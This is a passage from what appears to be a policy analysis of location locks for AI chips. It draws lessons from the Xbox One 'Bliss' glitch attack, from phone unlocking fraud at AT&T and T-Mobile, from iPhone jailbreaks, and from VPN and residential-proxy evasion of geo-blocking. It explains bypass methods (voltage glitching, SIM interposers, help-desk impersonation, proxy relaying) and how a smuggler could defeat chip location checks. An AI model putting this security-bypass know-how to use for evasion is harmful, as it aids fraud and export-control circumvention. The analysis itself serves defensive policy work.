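The exploit gave control of the virtual machine that runs apps, but of nothing beneath it. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that one of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, because owners could already control that virtual machine through an official developer mode. By mid-August Microsoft had fixed the flaw, removed Game Script from the store and blacklisted it, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

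The design had stopped attackers from running unapproved games, but the separation between compartments was imperfect and had not kept all the game files secret. In crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, a user who had worked on the exploit wrote that neither developer had expected to be able to read decrypted games from the apps' side. Another user said that people had already copied decrypted games off the console.

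### Two glitches in one start-up

Microsoft could never update the boot ROM, so it kept the code short. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the code at about 19 kilobytes. Microsoft wrote all of it in-house, and mike_hearn says it has no bugs. An attacker could still try glitching, as hackers had done on the Xbox 360.

Microsoft had prepared for that too. The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years* describes the defences:

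- The chip offered no reset pin to attack and no way to slow the clock.
- The boot ROM paused 37 times for random periods, so an attacker could not know which instruction was running at a given moment. The pauses took up about half of the roughly 300,000 instructions.
- Microsoft had disabled the diagnostic codes that would have shown how far start-up had got.
- Thirteen checkpoints looked for skipped steps and halted the console if they found any.
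- The code ran in walled-off regions of memory, so that taking over one task gave no access to the others.

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, presented his attack, called Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in 2026. It drops the processor's supply voltage for a tiny fraction of a second, twice during a single start-up. Gaasedelen tracked the chip's activity through small changes in the power it drew. An early voltage glitch switched the diagnostic codes back on, which let him see that activity much more clearly.

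The finished attack has two steps:

1. The first glitch interrupts the loop that sets up the walls between memory regions, so the processor never turns them on.
2. The second glitch disturbs the processor while it is copying data from flash storage. The attacker has chosen that data, and the disturbance makes the processor run it as a program.

Both steps come before the first signature check. The attacker can then decrypt every later stage of start-up, change it and run it.

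Each glitch works about 1% of the time. If the two are independent, the chance that both work in the same start-up is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

Assuming the equipment makes one attempt per second, the average wait is 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours. About 37% of runs would take longer than that. The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen's equipment succeeded within one to 30 minutes. An average of 15 minutes at the same odds would require about eleven attempts per second, so his equipment was probably faster than assumed here, or his later odds were better.

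Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* repeats a much lower estimate of one success in a million attempts. At one attempt per second, that would mean an average wait of 11.6 days, which is hard to reconcile with the 30-minute figure. The one-in-a-million estimate may reflect the search for the right timing, which took millions of attempts and wore out several storage chips.

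Without the isolation between memory regions, an attacker would have needed only the second glitch and, by the same calculation, waited 100 seconds on average. Requiring two glitches made the wait a hundred times longer, and requiring a third with the same odds would do so again. Long waits deter gamers, who want to play soon after turning on the console. They would deter a smuggler much less, because a server can run for months between restarts, and a thief who only wants a chip's secret key needs to succeed only once.

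Where the designers store such a key determines whether an attack like Bliss would yield it. Gaasedelen read out all the console's fuses and could also make its encryption hardware decrypt data for him. On an AI chip, a smuggler could not defeat a signal-delay check just by using the signing key in place, but could copy the key out if it were stored in readable fuses. Designers could reduce that risk by keeping the key where even the boot ROM cannot read it.

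### The models after 2013

Microsoft can't repair the consoles that Bliss affects, but Pure Xbox notes that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not the later Xbox One S or X. According to The CyberSec Guru, Microsoft had switched on monitors inside the chip that detect sudden voltage drops by the end of 2014. One user in crtasm's thread says that the first consoles already contained this protection but that Microsoft had not finished debugging it. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists glitch protection as a feature of the Xbox One X. Later chips also split the security processor's work between two cores.

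Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the circuits that read the monitors, but he has no plans to try. No one seems to have jailbroken a later model since. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026), which surveyed the wave of PS5 hacking that October, describes Xbox jailbreaks as a future possibility.

Owners of the 2013 model cannot yet buy a simple unlocking kit. The finished attack needs only a cheap controller board and a few soldered wires, and TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will package it as a modchip. Anyone selling one would have a small market of old consoles. mike_hearn points out that Microsoft could also identify 2013 models and treat them with suspicion online, even if it could no longer tell which ones their owners had altered. A location verifier could do the same with a compromised generation of AI chips, but it would then be distrusting every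 honest customer who owned one.

### Why nobody broke it sooner

Users in crtasm's thread offered two explanations besides the obvious one, good engineering. The first is that hackers had little to gain. One user said Microsoft had protected the console by making something "nobody cared enough about to hack", and most Xbox One games also came out on PC, where people could copy or modify them more easily.

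This probably reduced the number of attackers, but it doesn't explain the early years well. Microsoft didn't routinely release its own new games on PC until 2016, and a console owner without a gaming PC still had reason to pirate games. The PlayStation 4 (PS4), released the same month, also shared most of its big titles from outside studios with the PC, yet hackers broke into it. Chen said in 2019 that neither console had been cracked for piracy, but hackers had been running copied games on PS4s with older firmware since 2018. The comparison is imperfect because the PS4 sold far more units and had more games of its own.

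Compared with the PS4, the Xbox One stood out for the security of the software above its boot ROM. Attacking that software gave hackers almost nothing, whereas on the PS4 they got in through the web browser, network software and kernel, and had no need to go deeper. Prado knows of no widely documented public break of the PS4's hardware root of trust, so at that level Sony's console has lasted at least as long as Microsoft's.

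The other rival explanation is the developer mode, which lets owners run their own programs on an ordinary console. According to one user in the thread, a Microsoft developer described it as a deliberate way to keep hobbyists from working with pirates. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* had already suggested that official Linux support on the PlayStation 2 kept open-source programmers from attacking that console, "buying them time".

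Developer mode may have helped the Xbox One last from 2016 onwards, but something else must explain the first two years. Microsoft announced it on 30 March 2016 (SiliconANGLE, 2016), when the console was already 28 months old. Hackers had broken the first Xbox, the Xbox 360 and the Switch well before they reached that age. Even then, users complained that developer mode restricted memory, required identification and was unavailable on consoles Microsoft had banned.

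Gaasedelen's timetable is better evidence than any of these arguments. He started in early 2024, having never glitched a chip before, and had a working attack about two years later. That is a lot of work for an old games console, which supports the case for the design, but it is much less than twelve years. It seems that for most of the console's life nobody with the necessary skill worked on the boot ROM for long enough, perhaps because the rewards were small and many people thought the task was impossible.

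### From one researcher to a funded team

A funded team could have started in 2013, with experienced people and many consoles, rather than waiting for a hobbyist to take an interest. Some of the work could easily be divided among consoles. Three million timing attempts at one per second would take one console 35 days, but twenty consoles could finish in under two days. Working out what was happening inside the chip would speed up less, because each experiment depended on the one before.

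Gaasedelen also had advantages that a team in 2013 would have lacked. Chen's talk had described the defences, and AI tools helped Gaasedelen write software that imitated the boot ROM, so he could rehearse attacks without wiring up more hardware. According to mike_hearn, someone had also recovered the boot ROM's code by photographing the chip under an electron microscope, though a well-funded team could have paid for that work itself. Two years is therefore a plausible upper estimate of the time such a team would have needed to break the 2013 chip, but one case can't support anything more precise.

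His success is much weaker evidence about the later chips. Their voltage monitors work, and nobody has published an attack on them, so they might add a month to the job or defeat this method entirely. His success also doesn't show how cheaply a team could unlock chips in bulk, since Bliss requires soldering and a lucky start-up on every console. Microsoft chose not to defend against expensive laboratory work on the silicon, so the console's long survival is no evidence that a chip could withstand a state willing to pay for such work.

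An agency planning a location lock for AI chips should therefore use the two years of work as its benchmark, rather than the twelve years the console lasted. Smuggled chips would attract serious attackers from the first day, whereas an ageing console with few exclusive games did not.

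## SIM locks, bootloader locks and the trade in unlocking phones

Unlocking phones has been a business for more than twenty years, so phones are a better guide than the Xbox One to what attackers do when they can make money by breaking a lock. In the two largest American cases, the unlockers bribed phone-company staff or stole their passwords, then unlocked phones through the companies' own computers, with little work on the phones themselves.

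### Four separate controls

"Unlocking" a phone can mean removing any of four controls:

| Control | What it checks | Where the deciding information is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM lock | Whether the SIM card belongs to the carrier that sold the phone | In the phone's modem; for iPhones, in a signed record from Apple's servers | The carrier, often through the manufacturer |
| Bootloader lock | Whether the manufacturer signed the operating system | In keys and a setting inside the phone | The manufacturer, and the owner if the manufacturer allows it |
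| Activation lock | Whether the person setting up a wiped phone can sign in to the previous owner's account | On Apple's servers for iPhones; partly in the phone's storage on Android | The account holder, Apple or Google |
| IMEI blocklist | Whether somebody has reported the phone lost or stolen | In registers that network operators keep | The operators |

Removing one control leaves the others in place. A stolen phone with no SIM lock may still be on a blocklist. Replacing the operating system does not remove a carrier's SIM lock, because the modem runs separate software.

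The IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity) is a phone's 15-digit serial number. Eight digits identify the model, six identify the unit, and the last catches typing mistakes. A phone sends its IMEI to the network without a digital signature, so someone who alters the modem's software can make it send another phone's number. Britain made reprogramming an IMEI a crime in 2002. IAPS uses the stolen-handset list as an everyday example of attestation, but because the list relies on unsigned IMEIs, it is much weaker than the signed replies IAPS wants from AI chips.

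### Unlock codes and false SIM cards

Every SIM card holds a subscriber number that begins with a code for the country and the network. A SIM-locked phone checks this code against a list of permitted networks and connects only if the code is on the list. On older phones, a customer who had fulfilled the contract could remove the lock by typing in an unlock code from the carrier.

On many Nokia phones of around 2000, anyone who knew the formula could calculate that code from two numbers:

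unlock code = F(IMEI, network number)

Neither number was secret, and a phone displays its IMEI when the owner dials *#06#. Only the formula F was secret, and it was the same for every phone of a type. Once hackers had worked it out, free programs could produce a code for any of those phones, a class break much like the one caused by the shared key in the first Xbox.

Nokia later switched to longer codes that nobody could derive from the IMEI. The phone stored only a hash of the code, the kind of fingerprint that the Xbox 360 used to check its bootloader. Unlocking shops read out the hash over a cable and used graphics cards to try every possible code. A 15-digit code has 10^15 possibilities, so a machine that tests 10 billion a second finds the right one within about 28 hours.

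The first iPhone went on sale in June 2007, locked to AT&T in the United States. By August, George Hotz, who later published the PlayStation 3 key, had unlocked one with a method that required opening the phone. Software unlocks that needed no tools followed in September. On later iPhones, Apple's servers decide whether a phone is locked and send it a signed record when the owner activates it. Customers have no unlock code to enter, and forging the record would require Apple's signing key.

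Some people get around this arrangement with an interposer, a paper-thin circuit that fits between the SIM card and the phone. It works because only the network can check that a SIM card is genuine. The network sends a challenge that the card must answer with a secret key, but the phone accepts whatever subscriber number it reads. The interposer gives the phone a number from the permitted carrier, which satisfies the lock, and then lets the real card answer the network's challenge.

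Traders in China sold locked American and Japanese iPhones with an interposer included. These phones were cheaper than unlocked ones, partly because an Apple update could stop the interposer from working. The iPhones that Apple has sold in the United States since 2022 have no SIM slot, so there is nowhere to insert an interposer.

In 2013 Samsung region-locked the Galaxy Note 3. New phones sold in Europe had to be used first with a European SIM card, and then worked with cards from anywhere. Samsung wanted to stop traders from exporting cheap stock, but a trader could activate each phone before shipping it. An AI chip that checked its location only at installation would have the same weakness.

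### Bribery and malware at AT&T

AT&T sold phones at a discount or on interest-free instalments and locked them to keep customers on its network while they paid. Employees at its call centre in Bothell, Washington, could request unlocks for customers who qualified. In mid-2012, Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, contacted one of these employees through Facebook under the name Frank Zhang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. He offered the employee large sums to unlock phones secretly and asked them to recruit others.

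The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018) describes how the method changed as AT&T's defences did:

1. At first Fahd's group sent lists of IMEIs, which it got from businesses that sold unlocking to the public. The bribed employees entered the requests by hand.
2. In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a system that made this harder, and Fahd hired a programmer. In April employees installed malware that recorded how AT&T's internal software worked. The programmer used what it gathered to write a second program, which submitted requests automatically from a server outside the company.
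3. In October 2013 AT&T found the malware and identified several of the employees running it, who then left. From November 2014 Fahd recruited replacements. They plugged routers and wireless access points into AT&T's internal network, which let the group back in until September 2017.

AT&T limited its unlocking system to authenticated users on its internal network. The malware and the rogue hardware both sent false requests from inside that network, logged in with real employees' credentials.

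The indictment alleged that more than two million phones were unlocked, but AT&T later counted 1,900,033 in a forensic analysis. AT&T put its loss from customers who stopped paying for those phones at $201.5 million, or about $106 a phone. The group paid just over $1 million in bribes, or roughly 53 cents a phone. One insider allegedly received $428,500, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited*.

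At 53 cents an unlock, bribery was cheaper than almost any attack on the hardware could be. Soldering a modchip into a console costs more than that in labour alone. Bribery also made the strength of the phone's cryptography irrelevant, because AT&T was approving the unlocks and a phone cannot distinguish an honest approval from a corrupt one.

AT&T's most effective response was to find the insiders, which seems to have interrupted the scheme for about thirteen months. When AT&T had only tightened its procedure, the people running the scheme responded with better malware. It might have helped more to take the decision away from call-centre staff and have a separate system refuse to unlock any phone with money still owing. If a chipmaker's support staff or the keepers of a central registry could exempt AI chips from a location rule, they would need similar limits on what one corrupt employee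 could approve.

Fahd ran the scheme partly from Pakistan. Hong Kong authorities arrested him in February 2018 at the request of the United States and extradited him in August 2019. The arrest depended on Fahd being in a jurisdiction that would extradite him. He pleaded guilty in September 2020, and in 2021 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay $200.6 million in restitution.

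### Stolen passwords at T-Mobile

Argishti Khudaverdyan could log in as T-Mobile employees, so he did not need to bribe them. He unlocked phones for customers of T-Mobile, Sprint, AT&T and other carriers from August 2014 to June 2019, according to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022). He advertised through brokers, emails and websites, and falsely claimed that his unlocks were official.

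Some of the passwords came from emails that imitated T-Mobile's own and led employees to a login page, and he got others through T-Mobile's help desk. According to the IRS's *Former owner of T-Mobile retail store in Eagle Rock found guilty* (2022), he worked with people in overseas call centres to obtain ordinary employees' logins, which he used to look up personal details of more senior staff. He could then ring the help desk, pose as a senior employee and have that person's password reset. He and others took over more than 50 employees' accounts in this way.

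Khudaverdyan also co-owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles for the first half of 2017. The indictment alleged that he and his partner used the Wi-Fi inside T-Mobile shops to reach the company's internal network, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Owners of T-Mobile Retail Store Arrested on Federal Charges* (2019). If so, T-Mobile was treating a connection from inside a shop as a sign that the user was authorized, and the pair got past that check by connecting from one.

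T-Mobile ended Khudaverdyan's contract in June 2017 because of suspicious computer activity and his links to unauthorised unlocking, but he continued the scheme for two more years. It unlocked or unblocked hundreds of thousands of phones and brought in more than $25 million. In December 2022 a court sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to pay $28.5 million in restitution.

"Unblocking" a phone meant removing it from the blocklist of phones reported lost or stolen. The same stolen logins could therefore defeat two of the four controls, the SIM lock and the blocklist. The two are technically unrelated, but an attacker needed only one password if the carrier gave the same employees authority over both.

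### Bootloader locks that owners may open

Some makers let owners replace a phone's operating system. To allow this on a Google Pixel, the owner turns on a setting, connects the phone to a computer and sends a command, unless a carrier has forbidden it. The phone then erases all personal data, so that a thief cannot use the procedure to read the owner's files, and shows a warning every time it starts.

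Other makers attach conditions to bootloader unlocking or refuse it. Many Samsung phones used to allow unlocking but burned a fuse the first time they ran unapproved software, which permanently disabled features such as Samsung's payment service. In 2025, Samsung removed the unlocking option from its new system software. Huawei stopped giving out unlock codes in 2018. Xiaomi makes customers apply, and since 2025 has limited each account to one phone a year. Apple has never offered iPhone owners an official way to unlock the bootloader.

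Even after a user unlocks a phone's bootloader, banking and streaming apps can require an attestation that the bootloader is locked and the software is original. Google tightened these checks in 2025, and hobbyists responded by sharing attestation keys extracted from other phones. An altered phone can use such a key to sign a false attestation that it is unaltered.

Google revokes the leaked keys it finds, but doing so can penalise thousands of honest owners. Its rules generally had at least 100,000 phones share each key, so that apps could not use the key to track a person. Newer Android phones avoid this problem by fetching short-lived certificates from Google's servers. An exporter of AI chips wants to identify each chip, so it has no reason to make chips share keys.

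### iPhone jailbreaks since 2007

Apple doesn't let owners change the iPhone's operating system, so people who wanted to had to break in, or "jailbreak" the phone. They did so within weeks of the first iPhone's launch, and for about a decade new versions of the system rarely went more than a few months without being jailbroken. In 2010 and 2011 an owner could jailbreak some models just by visiting a website.

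The most damaging flaw was in the iPhone's boot ROM, in the code that handles USB connections before the operating system starts. In September 2019 a hacker called axi0mX published checkm8, which exploited this flaw. Like the Nintendo Switch exploit, checkm8 required only a cable. It worked on every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017), and Apple could not repair any of them.

Apple accidentally revealed the flaw in 2018, when it fixed a mistake in the USB code of a later start-up stage. By comparing the old and new versions of that code, axi0mX realised that the boot ROM contained the same mistake. A chipmaker that shares code between its boot ROM and its updatable software has the same problem, since each software patch may reveal a hole in the boot ROM, which can't be updated.

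The attack's effects disappeared when the phone restarted. It also did not reveal the owner's passcode, which a separate security processor protected. Phones with the next generation of main processor, on sale from September 2018, were not vulnerable.

Newer iPhones have been much harder to jailbreak. Hackers released jailbreaks for them that worked on software up to 2023, but by mid-2025 nobody had published a full jailbreak for iOS 17 or later on any iPhone made since the X. Better engineering is part of the reason. Apple added hardware that checks whether an attacker has tampered with the addresses a program jumps to, and Apple's servers must approve each installation of iOS, so owners can't go back to a vulnerable version once Apple stops approving it.

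Money probably also helps explain the lack of public iPhone jailbreaks. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward for reporting an attack to $2 million, and governments pay suppliers for tools that break into phones. Someone who finds a way into a current iPhone gives up a lot of money by publishing it, so the lack of public jailbreaks is weak evidence that iPhones are secure.

iPhones also enforce a rule about location. Since March 2024, European law has obliged Apple to allow app stores other than its own on iPhones in the European Union. Apple limits this to people whose accounts are registered there and whose phones are physically in the EU, with a grace period for travellers. Phones can enforce such a rule because, unlike most data-centre processors, they have satellite, Wi-Fi and mobile antennas.

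### Why stolen phones go to China

When someone in Britain reports a phone stolen, the carrier puts its IMEI on a blocklist that the other British networks also use. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs a shared international list, but each operator decides whether to consult it, and most Chinese networks don't. A phone blocked in London can therefore still make calls in Shenzhen, so the blocklist gives thieves a reason to export stolen phones.

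In October 2025, the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK’s largest phone theft crackdown* described a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 phones to China in twelve months, or up to 40% of the phones stolen in London. The investigation began after a box of about 1,000 iPhones bound for Hong Kong was found in a warehouse near Heathrow Airport, the South China Morning Post reported. Three men later admitted conspiring to handle stolen goods, according to Mobile News' *Three plead guilty following 40,000 mobile phone theft investigation*.

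A theft victim had traced an iPhone to that warehouse through Apple's tracking service. The tracking helped because the phone was still in Britain, where police could open the box. Owners often watch their phones travel on to Shenzhen, where British police can do nothing. *Experts offer tips to secure data* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a lost iPhone belonging to Stanley Yau, a Hong Kong pop star, also ended up in Shenzhen. Location reports for AI chips are likewise most useful while the chips are still in a country that will act on them.

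Apple's servers enforce its activation lock worldwide, which should have made a stolen iPhone almost worthless anywhere. The lock did help when Apple introduced it in September 2013. New York's attorney general reported that iPhone robberies over the next six months fell by 38% in San Francisco and 24% in London. But thieves adapted by going after the easiest target, a person who could remove the lock, as had happened at AT&T and T-Mobile. They took phones out of people's hands while the screens were unlocked, watched owners type their passcodes, or sent victims messages that appeared to come from Apple and asked for a password.

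Apple responded in January 2024 with a setting that requires a face or fingerprint scan and an hour's delay before anyone can change the account password when the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work. Unlike most location locks, which restrict the owner, this one protects the owner from thieves, so the owner has good reason to keep it working.

British politicians thought Apple, Google and Samsung should do more about phone theft. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records a hearing with the three companies and the Metropolitan Police on 3 June 2025. According to heise online's *Smartphone thefts in London*, police figures showed that thieves stole more than 80,000 smartphones in London in the previous year, and MPs and officers called the existing activation locks inadequate.

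The committee wanted Apple and Google to refuse cloud services to any phone on a blocklist, wherever it was. A phone without an app store or backups would be worth far less in Shenzhen, and the measure would not need the cooperation of Chinese networks. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, also pointed to evidence from Britain's mobile operators, who called blocking IMEIs in other countries a "necessary step", according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*.

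Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) defended the company's record as "strong and continuous action". LBC reported that Apple also told the committee it was considering remote blocking but was concerned about privacy and security. Under a worldwide block, a false report of theft, or a corrupt employee at any carrier allowed to make reports, could disable an honest person's phone.

The companies also argued that thieves mainly sold the phones for parts, which blocking cloud services would do little to stop. The Independent reported that MPs doubted this and cited a police figure that 78% of stolen devices had later connected. This suggests that most stolen phones were switched on again, though a dealer might turn one on to test it before taking it apart. An AI processor has much less value as parts, so a block that disabled it would hurt a smuggler more than a phone block hurts a thief.

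### The right to unlock in American law

The DMCA, the American law against breaking copy protection, also covers the software on phones. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions. Phone owners got an exemption for SIM unlocking in 2006, but the Librarian let it lapse for phones bought after 26 January 2013. More than 100,000 people signed a petition in protest. The Obama administration supported them, and in September 2013 it formally asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, to make carriers unlock phones on request, according to Space War's *White House asks FCC to make cellphone unlocking legal* (2013).

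Congress settled the copyright dispute with the Unlocking Consumer Choice and Wireless Competition Act, which President Obama signed on 1 August 2014. It restored the unlocking exemption and let owners have someone else unlock their phones for them. The Librarian has since renewed that exemption, along with one for jailbreaking phones that dates from 2010. The Copyright Office had refused such an exemption to people who bypassed DVD region codes. But the act doesn't require carriers to help with unlocking, and it gave no defense to Fahd or Khudaverdyan, whose crimes were fraud and computer intrusion.

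The FCC decides whether carriers must unlock phones. In 2007 it attached a ban on locking to some of the radio frequencies it was about to auction, and Verizon bought most of them. The other big carriers follow a voluntary industry code, under which they unlock phones on monthly contracts once the customer has paid off the phone, and prepaid phones within a year.

Verizon argued that the ban on locking its phones made it a target for fraud. In 2019 the FCC let it lock phones for 60 days, and on 12 January 2026 it removed that limit. The FCC's *Service Rules for the 698-746, 747-762 and 777-792 MHz Bands* (2026) cites Verizon's estimate that it lost 784,703 devices to fraud in 2023. Verizon also described a scheme around New York in which traffickers bought 18,000 discounted iPhones on $30-a-month plans, paid for one month, never used the phones and put them up for sale. Verizon says that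 a trafficked phone can fetch a premium of $300 or more, largely from buyers in countries such as Russia, China and Cuba.

The order also contains a rare before-and-after measurement of how the length of a lock affects fraud. In 2021 Verizon bought TracFone, a prepaid company that had locked its phones for a year, and cut the lock to 60 days. Verizon reported that fraud then rose by about 55%. That number appears to come from a consultant's finding that the number of iPhones whose users left after two payments or fewer rose by 55.4% in 2023. Some of those users may have been honest customers changing carriers. The FCC reasonably replied that ordinary reasons for leaving would not suddenly have become more common after the takeover. But without a control group, the comparison can't show how much of the rise was fraud.

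Opponents noted that AT&T and T-Mobile report plenty of fraud despite longer locks. They also argued that Britain and Canada had banned locked phones without a meaningful rise in fraud. The FCC set the foreign evidence aside because the case concerned only Verizon. A longer lock probably makes reselling discounted phones less profitable, since the trafficker has to pay for more months of service or buy an illicit unlock, but it does much less against someone who can get unlocks for 53 cents.

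On 5 June 2026 the FCC gave the same waiver to Appalachian Wireless, a small Kentucky carrier that leases some of Verizon's frequencies. *Apple closes unlocked iPhone loophole for T-Mobile and Verizon buyers* (Chawake, 2026) reports that in July Apple ended an arrangement that had let T-Mobile and Verizon customers buy an iPhone on credit and use it on any network. American phone buyers were therefore more locked in by mid-2026 than a year earlier.

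Both waivers last only until the FCC sets a rule for the whole industry. In July 2024, the FCC voted unanimously to propose a rule that would make every carrier unlock phones after 60 days, except those bought through fraud (Communications Daily, *Handset Unlocking NPRM and Other Meeting Items Get Unanimous Approval*, 2024). A March 2026 letter asked for automatic unlocking after 180 days, three times as long as the FCC had proposed (Office of Senator Lummis, 2026). Four Republican lawmakers pressed the FCC in July to set a deadline (Broadband Breakfast, *GOP Lawmakers Want FCC to Require Phone Unlocking*, 2026). On 30 November, the satellite and wireless company EchoStar and five industry and consumer groups also asked for 180 days (Keith, *EchoStar, Consumer Groups Urge FCC to Require Phone Unlocking After 180 Days*, 2026).

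## Streaming services, VPNs and proxy detection

Online services that use geo-blocking refuse access based on a user's apparent location. Netflix, for example, decides on its own servers which films to offer, so a viewer who wants another country's catalogue can't get it by breaking copy protection on their own device. They have to make their connection appear to come from that country. Geo-blocking is therefore a better precedent for checking where an AI chip is than for disabling it.

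Geo-blocking has the same commercial origin as DVD regions. Studios sell the rights to a film country by country, and Elkins describes how streaming services restrict access by country to comply with those licences.

### How a service guesses where a viewer is

Every internet connection has an IP address, a number that other computers use to send replies. The number contains no location, so a streaming service looks up the address in a commercial database that assigns a place to each block of addresses, based on registration records, information from network operators and measurements of signal delay.

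These databases are reliable at identifying countries but much less reliable at locating addresses within them. Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Prefix*, tested four of them against 37,302 observations from known places in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country less than 1% of the time. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed networks but 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, whose operators often spread one block of addresses over a large area. In Asia, every database was wrong by more than 100 km for over half the observations. Two databases placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

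The study describes honest users, because the researchers filtered out addresses that looked like VPNs. Rankings of the databases differ between studies. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) found that IPinfo's locations agreed with delay measurements more often than its competitors' did, but Marques and Gasser both work for IPinfo. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) also put IPinfo first, with the right city for 78.3% of the servers tested, while Nabi and colleagues found that IP2Location had the smallest median error on fixed networks.

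A service can also use other signals:

- The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and so usually the country.
- The account's history shows where the customer signed up and normally connects.
- The device has a language and a time zone.
- Apple and Google tie a customer's app store to a country, normally through billing details.

Most of these signals show a customer's home country rather than their current location. A French subscriber on holiday in Spain, for example, still has a French card. Since April 2018, EU law has required paid streaming services to give travelling subscribers their home catalogue. A service may verify the home country with at most two checks from a fixed list, which includes payment details and utility bills. An IP address alone is not enough. Customers can easily fake some of the signals by changing their time zone setting or paying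 with a foreign gift card.

### From VPN servers to home connections

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a customer's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which forwards the traffic under the server's own IP address. A viewer in Doha who uses a VPN server in Chicago appears to be in Chicago. The VPN company only has to rent a server in each country it wants to offer.

For years Netflix did little about this. In 2013 a Sony Pictures executive complained, in an email that hackers later stole, that Netflix was resisting stricter payment checks because it feared putting off legitimate customers. In January 2016 Netflix opened in 130 more countries, and about a week later it announced that it would block people who used VPNs and similar relays, known as proxies. The contest then went roughly as follows:

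1. Netflix blocked addresses belonging to data centres, where VPN companies rented their servers. Few people watch television from a data centre, so this harmed relatively few honest customers. Those it did harm included users of a free service from Hurricane Electric, an American network company, that gave homes access to IPv6, the newer type of address.
2. VPN companies rented new addresses and moved their customers whenever a block appeared. A streaming service could respond by looking for addresses with an improbable number of accounts.
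3. Some VPN companies bought access to residential proxies, which relay traffic through home internet connections. The address then belongs to an ordinary internet provider, so a list of data-centre addresses doesn't include it.
4. In August 2021 Netflix began blocking residential addresses as well. Subscribers who had no VPN complained that most of the catalogue had disappeared, leaving mainly Netflix's own productions.

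Counting the accounts at an address is a poor test for proxies because many honest customers share addresses. IPv4 addresses, the older type, are scarce, so some providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) found in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses* that, in a week of traffic from July 2025, less than 2% of active IPv4 addresses carried more than 40% of the traffic because so many people shared them. About 14% of this heavily shared traffic came from cloud companies, largely through proxy services. A busy address could therefore belong to a proxy or a mobile operator, and blocking it on suspicion might cut off thousands of people.

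### The companies that sell home connections

A residential proxy company needs its software running in very many homes. Some companies pay people to install an app. Others pay developers to hide the software in games or weather apps, or get it preinstalled on cheap television boxes. The largest company, Bright Data, has over 72 million home IP addresses in 195 countries, according to *Beyond RTT* (Ali, Yoosuf and colleagues, 2026). Its network grew out of Hola, a free VPN popular with people who wanted to watch foreign television. In exchange for the free service, Hola's users let other customers' traffic pass through their connections.

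Proxy customers can reliably choose the country their traffic appears to come from. *Empirically Measuring Data Localization in the EU* (2025) describes a test in which researchers sent 2,319 requests through Bright Data to their own server. According to a commercial location database, all but five arrived from the country and network Bright Data had promised.

Residential proxies are an expensive way to watch films because proxy providers usually charge by the gigabyte. At an illustrative $3 a gigabyte, and 3 gigabytes an hour for high definition, a two-hour film costs $18 to relay, about as much as a month's subscription. Some unblocking services avoid most of this cost by relaying only the request that reveals the viewer's location, while the film streams directly to the viewer.

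A location check on an AI chip would send just as little data. If a regulator relied on IP addresses and each chip sent one kilobyte every hour, a smuggler with 1,000 chips would have to relay about 8.8 gigabytes a year, at a cost of $26. An IP address is therefore almost worthless as evidence against someone trying to deceive the regulator, even though it gives the right country for more than 99% of honest users.

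### The actions against IPIDEA and NetNut

Residential proxies also hide fraud and espionage, and in 2026 Google and the American authorities acted against two of the largest networks. On 28 January Google announced that it had taken down internet domains belonging to IPIDEA (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). IPIDEA, which operated from China, had advertised more than 6.1 million addresses updated daily, according to The Hacker News (2026). Google said it had seen more than 550 hacking groups use the network in one week that month.

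The best figures for the operation's effect come from Lumen, an American network company that helped with it. CyberScoop's *Google's disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network* reports that Lumen counted about 8.5 million devices a day connecting to IPIDEA's servers before the operation and about 5 million afterwards, a drop of about 40%. Lumen thought the true number beforehand was 10 to 11 million, because it could not see all the devices.

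Customers moved to other sellers, especially NetNut, owned by the Nasdaq-listed Israeli company Alarum Technologies. On 2 July the FBI seized hundreds of domains connected with NetNut, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026). Alarum had earlier disputed that NetNut was a botnet (a network of hijacked devices). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) put NetNut's size at 2 million devices or more. The group had also learned that operators who lose devices buy capacity from competitors and resell it under their own names.

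Nobody knows how many homes are involved. The Digital Citizens Alliance, a campaign group, claimed in June that proxy services had used 20 million American connections (Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*). Counts of IP addresses can exceed the number of devices, since many home connections change address from time to time. But even the lowest of these figures is far more than a chip smuggler would need, because one cooperative household in Malaysia could relay the checks for a whole data centre.

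### Detecting a relay by its delay

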